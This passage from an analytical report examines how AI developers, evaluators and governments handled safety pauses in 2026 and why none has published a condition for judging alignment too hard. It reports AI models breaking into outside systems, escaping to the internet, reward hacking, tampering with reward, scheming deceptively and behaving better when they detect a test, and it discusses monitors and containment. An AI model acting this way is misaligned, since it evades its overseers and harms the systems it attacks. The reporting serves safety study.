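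That dispute shows that a company can lose government contracts by holding to a specific refusal. Anthropic named two uses it wouldn't allow and didn't back down when its biggest potential customer objected. The dispute was about military use, so it doesn't show that a government would punish a company for saying that alignment is too hard. But if Anthropic halted development under a published condition, an administration that wants to stay ahead of China might object just as strongly. That risk is a reason for vagueness that has little to do with profit from ordinary customers.

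Developers have supported some binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California's legislature passed it, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. When Florida asked for an order against OpenAI alone, the company's spokesman replied that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". A developer held back by the collective action problem would say this, but so would one that thought strict national rules were unlikely and wanted to avoid state ones. The endorsements are therefore hard to interpret until a demanding bill has a real chance of passing.

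The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September is much weaker. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so it adds no legal penalty for writing an exact condition or for failing to write one.

### Would uniform rules remove the penalty?

Exact promises expose a company to extra liability because each company is answerable for its own words. If a regulator set one condition for every company, a vague framework would no longer protect a company, and the first to be exact would no longer be the only one exposed. Suppose the invented audit condition became law for every large developer, with a state-appointed laboratory planting the goals. A company could then be sued for breaking the rule even if it had never promised anything. The rule would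 also bind its rivals, at least those within the regulator's reach, which is the main thing Karnofsky thinks a lone promise can't do.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in May, would take a step in this direction by having the state set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. But the standards are meant to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the bill doesn't define "unreasonable". The legislators who drafted it don't sell AI models, yet their wording is about as vague as Anthropic's "strong argument", perhaps because they didn't know what to measure either and left the question to the regulator. Uniform rules would remove the legal penalty for being exact, but someone would still have to decide what to require.

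No current law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU contains a pessimism condition. The closest American rule requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The rule specifies an observation about alignment, a rough threshold and a deadline, but it requires only a report to the state. The European code goes further, because a developer that can't make a model's risk acceptable isn't supposed to continue with that model. The developer can still try again with the next one, however many times its methods have failed.

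## How developers decided to pause and resume in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most important work for safety reasons in 2026. Neither had published a rule for recognising that alignment is too hard, so their decisions show how they use the discretion their policies leave them.

Most of the stops followed incidents in which models went beyond what their developers had authorised. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September a model that OpenAI was training got onto the internet, though it was not supposed to have access. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

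### What stopped, and for how long

| Decision | Trigger | Did a published condition require it? | Grounds for restarting | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some training and delays Astra (August) | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | Partly: the Critical cyber threshold calls for stronger safeguards | New safety and security requirements in place | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August |
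| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A model in training gained internet access | None cited | Security tests, repairs and better monitoring | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | In internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Only a general one, that safeguards be sufficient | Meeting OpenAI's standards | Missed its planned October release |
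| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and riskier training environments (summer) | The incidents of unauthorised access | None cited | New monitoring and isolation, and manual review of some environments | Several weeks for most training; some environments still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | No incident | No, Anthropic acted voluntarily | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

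Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. Meta also delayed a Muse model. ETV Bharat reported that month that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited safety and security concerns about the model while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic each made these decisions themselves and announced only that "we" had paused, without naming the person or committee responsible. None of the pauses was a complete halt. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations in August (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic is still doing small-scale research while it delays pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

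Both companies had also interrupted work before the summer's incidents became public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model on long tasks saw failures that the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the task. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for roughly a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments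 and reinstated those only once they were fixed.

Anthropic disclosed this work on 31 August. Earlier that month, it had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic had only wanted to look careful, it would have announced its pauses sooner. However, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and talk of pauses may have appealed less to investors than to safety researchers. That would fit the models of a speaker with several audiences, but Anthropic may also have been waiting until its investigation was further along.

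### Why security decided the restarts

In mid-August, OpenAI wrote that it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, while it established "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on 28 August, explaining in *Path to Astra* (2026) that new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI had new evidence about alignment by then. It had built a test in which a model faces a very hard cybersecurity task and can cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while Astra never tried it. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and reported that it was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope.

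But OpenAI didn't say what rate would have kept the run on hold. It may well have had figures in mind, since it said it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". Within a month it had shelved Astra's successor over the model's failures to stay within its authorised scope, an area where Astra had improved. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't judge how serious that setback was, beyond knowing that it was bad enough to delay a release.

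OpenAI's restart in October depended even more on security. It had teams of agents attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down, and resumed training on 1 October. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This finding is about how hard it is to escape undetected, and doesn't show whether the models would try.

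The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had disclosed several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

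OpenAI did keep one restriction. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and will do so until it feels its safeguards are adequate. Its three reasons were the "current state of alignment research", the state of its monitoring and the state of the internet's security, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Of the year's decisions, this one came closest to a judgement that alignment is hard, because OpenAI in effect admitted that it couldn't yet trust its models with internet access. It responded by containing them.

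Companies have a good reason to make restarts depend on containment. A company can hire people or use agents to try to break out of a sealed environment, then repair the holes they find. It has no equally direct way to find out what a model would do if it escaped. The honest-uncertainty explanation therefore predicts restarts like these. But making restarts depend on containment is also convenient for a company in a hurry, because it can repair an environment in days without settling why the model tried to escape.

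Anthropic suspected that faulty training environments were partly responsible for its models' misbehaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less. The company concluded that a lot of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take harmful actions to succeed at its task, though it doesn't think this is the only cause of misalignment.

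A failure with a known cause looks fixable, so this experiment gives Anthropic a reason not to treat the summer's incidents as proof that alignment is too hard. Anthropic also admitted that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, a problem that better reviewing would presumably reduce.

However, Anthropic acknowledged in September that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Missing serious misalignment in real models is more worrying than missing a goal planted for an exercise. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic had called the failure of safety techniques a key indicator that the problem might be insoluble. This time it added tests for the behaviour it had missed, called the subject "unsettled science" and supported coordinated pacing. That is a sensible response to one failure,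 but Anthropic didn't say how many more would change its view.

### Small rules that were precise

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold shows that a published condition can lead to action before the evidence is conclusive. On 7 August, OpenAI said that its Astra model might meet the threshold and delayed parts of the model's development. It also voluntarily told the White House its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

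Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to avoid such findings. OpenAI was probably under less pressure in this case, because it could supply the required safeguards fairly quickly. It confirmed the finding less than four weeks after the first warning, and by then it had also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Anthropic was likewise able to provide its level 3 protections.

OpenAI has an even more precise rule for individual training runs. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

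This rule has all four parts of a crisp condition. It also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, as Anthropic tried to do for alignment as a whole in its 2023 essay. Although monitors make mistakes, OpenAI set a deadline and decided in advance what would happen when people couldn't agree on the evidence. A false alarm here delays one run by a few hours, whereas a false alarm about the whole research programme might delay it by months. It is also much easier to define a crossed security boundary than a failed programme. Either difference could explain why OpenAI has a rule for the run but none for the programme.

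### The promises that followed

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

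Anthropic has committed to letting evaluators check that it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models still in training. But the commitment doesn't specify what finding would count as too bad, or what Anthropic would do about one beyond letting the evaluators report it. The evaluators' access may also be narrower than promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

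Amodei's essay also weakens one excuse for leaving the evidence unspecified. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he thinks today's models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. If so, researchers should be better able to say what bad news would look like than they were when Olah wrote that there was no real empirical evidence. Amodei gives a rough date for one danger, but doesn't say what would follow if signs of it appeared. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

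OpenAI proposed in September that safety cases should precede large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

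A rule of this kind supplies two of the four parts. The observation is whether the developer can make the argument, and the consequence of failing is that the developer delays the training run. Somebody still has to decide what "acceptably safe" means and who judges the argument. Anthropic left the same gap with its "strong argument". Before training begins, the developer also has to predict the model's behaviour from smaller models, and new problems may appear as models grow. A developer that kept failing to make its case would at least have a visible record of those failures, and it could promise to reconsider its approach after, say, three of them.

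OpenAI's other promises leave more to its own judgement. In September, OpenAI wrote that it would "slow or stop" work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard if going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. Altman explained the August pause by saying that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Both statements include a consequence, but the only trigger in Altman's is how the company's leaders feel about its progress.

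Amodei's pledge on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, has the same weakness. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident. The company decides when it is confident, so it could keep this promise by waiting a week or ten years.

Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeated that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He also cited his belief that AI can be built safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

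Amodei's promise to halt goes further than the 2023 essay's promise to sound the alarm, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. The collective-action explanation predicts that a developer will describe the evidence but not promise to halt alone, whereas Amodei made the promise without describing the evidence. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei didn't explain how he would find out that AI couldn't be built safely. One remark in an essay may not reflect company policy, and Anthropic's policy promises to delay only in certain situations involving rivals. Still, fear of losing a race can't explain why Amodei left out the evidence.

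Anthropic announced one exact rule with the same essay. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. This gives its researchers time to study the model first. The rule is a trial and exempts safety and security research. The period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on every developer, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out. The shorter period would fit a company that worries about rivals, but it would also fit one that prefers rules that demand little of it.

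Amodei also wants the authorities to be able to block the training or release of any model that doesn't meet safety standards suited to its abilities. A regulator would then make the decision that Anthropic now makes for itself. In the economic models, leaders would make such a request if they doubted their company's future resolve, or if they would gladly stop as long as their rivals had to as well.

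### How much the stops count against self-interest

Developers have stopped valuable work, which counts against the simplest self-interested explanation for their vagueness, that they avoid precise conditions so that they never have to stop anything valuable. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, as Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

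The companies are the main source for these costs, and some critics doubt that they were large. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay and two more models ten days before its shares were listed. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. On the morning that Anthropic's delay made headlines, its shares rose by about 7 per cent. (A stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't tell us much about the delay.)

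A selfish company might also have paused after the break-ins. Continuing could have led to another incident, followed by lawsuits and new regulation, so a short pause may have been cheaper. Anthropic's current delay is better evidence of restraint because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. He says the delay has helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

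Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real, though. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its registration statement. A false statement there could have led to a lawsuit, so even Tech Trenches believes that the schedule changed in some way.

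A subtler form of self-interest fits the record better. Developers may be willing to stop for a few weeks but mainly want to control when they start again, which vague conditions let them do. OpenAI could resume after an 11-day pause in September and October because it had never said what it would need to see first, and nobody outside the company could say whether it should have waited 30 days. Honest uncertainty would also leave the date open, because a company that has just discovered a problem can't know how long the repairs will take. But it could still have said beforehand what repairs it would require and who outside the company would check them.

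The stops provide less evidence about the collective action problem. Each company acted alone, without waiting for the other to agree. This shows that a brief stop is feasible without an agreement, but Karnofsky was mostly worried about a pause that lasts for years. Anthropic did influence a rival when it committed to embedded evaluators. Altman backed the idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Letting in evaluators sets a company back much less in the race than stopping does, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a halt.

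Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. It hasn't published what would count as good enough. If training begins on time, outsiders will know that Anthropic was satisfied but not what would have made it wait.

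## Whether nonprofits and government institutes face weaker pressures

If fear of losing revenue stops developers from saying when they would give up on their approach to alignment, people with less revenue at stake should find it easier to say. Many people are in that position, including some company researchers who speak only for themselves, staff at several nonprofits that test the companies' models, and staff at government institutes in Britain and the United States that do the same. They share most of the companies' uncertainty about alignment.

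### Why a probability is not a condition

Some researchers are much blunter than their employers are in published documents. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's registration statement, filed about seven weeks later, mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering matter.

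In July 2023 Amodei saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI would go wrong (Fortune, 2023). By September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He may have become more pessimistic, or he may have been answering a slightly different question. People call these estimates p(doom), a term Amodei says he hates, and they disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Many also count misuse, which could cause a catastrophe even if alignment went well.

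Hubinger's own figures show how easy it is to misread such estimates. In early 2024 he estimated the chances that three ways of training models would lead to catastrophic misalignment. He gave 5–10 per cent to training on text alone and 20–25 per cent to training on long-term goals, both described above. He gave 10–15 per cent to a third, in which training with rewards picks out a misaligned character from the many that a model can play. If the three were independent, the midpoints would imply a 37 per cent chance of at least one. His 2026 figure of "over 10 per cent" doesn't necessarily mean he had become more hopeful, because it is a minimum and concerns extinction within ten years, whereas the earlier figures concern whether a problem would turn out to be catastrophic at all.

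A researcher's probability is more useful for writing a condition if she also says what would change it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that present methods are hopeless, and that auditors are four times as likely to fail the invented test with planted goals if the methods are hopeless as if they aren't. A failure would raise her estimate to 31 per cent. A colleague who started at 30 per cent and read the evidence the same way would end up at 63 per cent. Although they disagree about the danger, they could write that part of the condition together because they agree on how strong the evidence is.

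Nonprofits and government institutes would still need to decide when to stop, which depends on how much stopping would reduce the danger. Suppose a halt does 1 per cent as much harm as the catastrophe would. If the halt halved the danger, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe was above 2 per cent. If it removed only a fiftieth of the danger, because rivals carried on, the probability would have to be above 50 per cent. So Hubinger could believe everything he wrote and still want Anthropic to keep training models.

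In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger went beyond probabilities and described what the hard version of the problem would look like. Models would be good at hiding their misalignment, and training them to run a business for profit over long periods would reward them for gathering resources and power. He wanted researchers to deliberately create this kind of misalignment in test models, partly to produce evidence that would convince the rest of the world. He therefore described what evidence would support pessimism, but not how much would be enough, who would decide, or what should follow beyond more research.

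He wrote the essay for colleagues at Anthropic and adapted it for the public about a month later. Fear of investors or regulators is therefore a poor explanation for the missing threshold, unless he removed one before publishing.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without "more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Unlike most people who make such forecasts, he now has a formal role in overseeing a developer, so he could press for a definition of "more robust".

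Individuals also face financial pressure, since many of them own company stock. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. One candidate admitted that they wouldn't be happy, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously enough to want staff who could accept it. But asking the question doesn't commit the company to anything, and candidates who want the job know which answer the interviewer hopes to hear.

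Individuals put numbers on their beliefs despite uncertainty, which weakens uncertainty as an excuse for companies that don't. A developer could survey its alignment researchers anonymously every year, with a fixed definition of failure, and publish the spread of answers. Olah declined to give official probabilities in 2023, which was reasonable for a company with no settled view, but a survey wouldn't require a settled view. However, most individuals who are free to speak haven't written down what would convince them that alignment is too hard, so employers' caution can't be the only obstacle.

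### Evaluators that rely on the companies for access

METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all study whether AI models are dangerous. None of them appears to have published a full statement of what would show that alignment is too hard, either for the field or for a particular developer. This is weaker evidence than the gaps in a company's safety framework, because a nonprofit's views are spread over many papers and posts, and one of them could contain such a statement.

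METR is quite exact about capabilities but less exact about alignment. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it suggested that it would start to worry about some catastrophic risks if a model could complete half of the software tasks that take people about 40 hours. GPT-5 was far below that level. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage since the company's pilot report in 2025, and each time has judged whether the argument was good enough. It has published its reasons but no general standard that an argument must meet. METR can't stop a company's training, so the only consequence it could promise is to speak out.

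Apollo has probably come closer to calling for a halt. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from people. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version. But Apollo hadn't announced in advance how much deception would be too much, and its advice concerned one version of one model rather than the methods used to train it.

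A later experiment suggests why a threshold would have been hard to choose. Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as quietly breaking rules or withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which made it behave better. If Apollo had set a limit of 1 per cent, the model would have passed without anyone knowing how much of the improvement was real.

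Redwood works on control, or ways to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. Because it already plans for alignment to fail, it has less need to say what would convince it that alignment is too hard. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, argued in 2024 that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. Colleagues could dismiss the attempt as a fluke or as the model playing a role, and would point out that rivals weren't stopping. The Hugging Face breach was a partial test of this, and OpenAI did pause some of its training. Shlegeris's argument is a good reason to agree beforehand on what such an event would mean, while nobody has a particular model to defend.

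In 2024, researchers from these three nonprofits and the British institute worked with others on a paper about how developers could argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe by scheming. They concluded that researchers couldn't yet be confident in many of the assumptions such an argument needs. This was a frank assessment of the science, and it came partly from people with no AI models to sell. But they didn't say how long developers could keep failing to support those assumptions before someone should conclude that the approach had failed.

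### What evaluators could lose

An evaluator that publicly called a company's alignment methods hopeless might lose access to the models it studies. METR refuses money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. The companies can also restrict what evaluators publish. METR disclosed at the time that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.

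Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial condition, but it is hard to see how anyone could study unreleased models without depending on the company for access.

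Critics think these ties are disqualifying. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

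People also move between AI developers and the nonprofits that evaluate them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and METR began as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic and that Josh Engels came from Google DeepMind. Such people know a company's weak points, which is useful in an evaluator. But some evaluators may also hope to work for a developer later, and Barnes has written that the pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit.

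METR also tries to be neutral. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, someone who hires for METR said its approach is to be boring and straightforward, and to explain rather than persuade. METR might worry that saying what would make it call for a halt would make it look like a campaign group. It already has political critics, including Donald Trump's technology adviser David Sacks, and a developer could use any appearance of bias to dismiss its findings.

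This pressure hasn't kept evaluators quiet about specific problems. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the automated-research threshold, METR and Redwood disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and Apollo gave Anthropic unwelcome advice about Claude Opus 4. But a company can fix a weakness or retrain a model, and it may be grateful to the evaluator that found the problem. It would have much less use for an evaluator that thought the company's whole approach was failing.

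### Donated shares and a few large donors

METR announced in August that it had raised $71m in six months. Its donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, and funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office to help assess loss-of-control risks.

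METR has become stricter about donations from AI company employees. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to these donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding. By March 2026 METR still described a partial ban, though it said it was much stricter in practice, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. On its website, METR now rules out any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer. This is a precise rule that could cost METR a lot of money, and developers have rarely adopted rules like it for deciding that alignment is too hard, although it is much easier to check where a donor works than whether alignment is failing.

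Other groups have been less strict. Transformer found that the research group Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from those companies' staff.

These rules matter because Anthropic's stock could soon pay for a great deal of charity:

| Source | Approximate value | What could limit its use for AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
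| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112bn | They can choose any cause |
| Other employees' pledges | $23bn | They may not follow through, and can choose any cause |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | $53bn | It depends on staff making the donations |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80bn | It won't pay for lobbying or political giving |

The first figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* and uses the offer price of $83. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives the other three, which are TechCrunch's estimates, and uses a price of about $95 for the fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports the fund's limit on political spending.

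Very little of this has gone to safety nonprofits so far, at least on the public record. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200m to study how AI affects workers, and several of the charities preparing for donations work on poverty or animal welfare. But about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest AI safety research will be one of the main beneficiaries. If safety nonprofits received 1 per cent of the staff pledges and the match, they would get $760m, more than ten times what METR raised in six months.

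A nonprofit expecting some of that money would have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price. A 10 per cent fall would cut the staff pledges and the match by $7.6bn, so a group that called for Anthropic to halt might be calling for something that would shrink its own future budget. The donors' preferences matter too. Transformer predicts that PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the race to superintelligence, are unlikely to receive much of the money, whereas groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible may do well. But some donors may be worried enough about AI to fund their employer's harshest critics.

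Stricter rules about employees only partly solve the problem, because a few wealthy donors already support much of the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8bn to various causes since 2014 and admits that it provides a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety. Transformer discloses that it, too, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving long before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Dustin Moskovitz, its main backer, invested early in Anthropic and later moved his stake into a nonprofit.

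Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the writer Kevin Bass's claim that this stake indirectly supports METR. Protos didn't check the claim, and Coefficient's chief executive has said that the shares didn't go to his organisation, so the allegation is weak evidence about METR. But it points to a gap in the usual conflict-of-interest rules, because a nonprofit could refuse every donation from AI companies and their staff and still depend on a foundation that owns their stock.

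In November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published a letter asking companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that many of the group's members share people and draw on the same pool of effective-altruist money. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. If that is right, agreement among the twelve might provide little more evidence than agreement among two or three.

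### How MIRI gave up on its own research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has already concluded that alignment is too hard for any current approach. Its researchers worked on the problem for years before today's AI companies existed. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In early 2024 it shifted its focus to policy and public communication because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2025 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt.

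MIRI concluded that its own work was failing, said so publicly and changed course, which is what a pessimism condition is supposed to make an organisation do. It seems to have done this without a published threshold or deadline. Its leaders relied mainly on their own sense that progress was too slow. MIRI had no product to protect and didn't need a company's permission to study anything, so neither revenue nor access can explain why it hadn't specified beforehand what failure would look like. Research progress is hard to measure even for people willing to accept bad news.

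But MIRI's leaders were already much more pessimistic than most researchers, and they gave up far less by abandoning a small research programme than OpenAI would by stopping training models. People who expect to fail may not need a rule to recognise failure. A rule is more useful to an organisation that is optimistic or has billions of dollars at stake.

MIRI has also been precise about the halt it wants. In a draft treaty published in 2025, its researchers proposed a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, with inspections to enforce it. MIRI is much less exact about the reverse of a pessimism condition, the evidence that would make it safe to end the halt. It has its own reasons to leave this vague, because its donors and readers expect it to warn them, and admitting that alignment was going well would somewhat damage its reputation.

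### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and both have since renamed theirs. In February 2025 the British government turned its institute into the AI Security Institute, with a stronger focus on crime and national security. It presented the change as a way to "unleash growth" and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said innovators would no longer be limited by regulation imposed in the name of national security. He also gave the center the job of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

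The British institute is much bigger. It grew out of a taskforce with £100m of initial funding and later put its annual budget at about £66m. Congress allowed up to $10m for its American counterpart in 2024. Neither can block a model's release. They test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, such as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute in August 2024. A company could withdraw, so the institutes depend on companies for access much as the nonprofits do. They also hire from the same small group of people as the nonprofits. Christiano founded the organisation that produced METR, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and later joined OpenAI's board.

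The British institute launched a fund of more than £15m for alignment research in July 2025, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that progress wasn't keeping up with the pace of AI development. His warning is close to what a developer would say in a near-pessimistic scenario, but he didn't say how far behind alignment research would have to fall before the government should act. The institute is much more exact about capabilities. In a report that December, it found that models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

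The British institute also has financial links with the companies. Anthropic was an original backer of the alignment fund, and OpenAI contributed in 2026. The money pays for outside research, not model testing, and the sums are small for the companies. The institute has been willing to embarrass its partners, as it did in its report on Claude Mythos 5.

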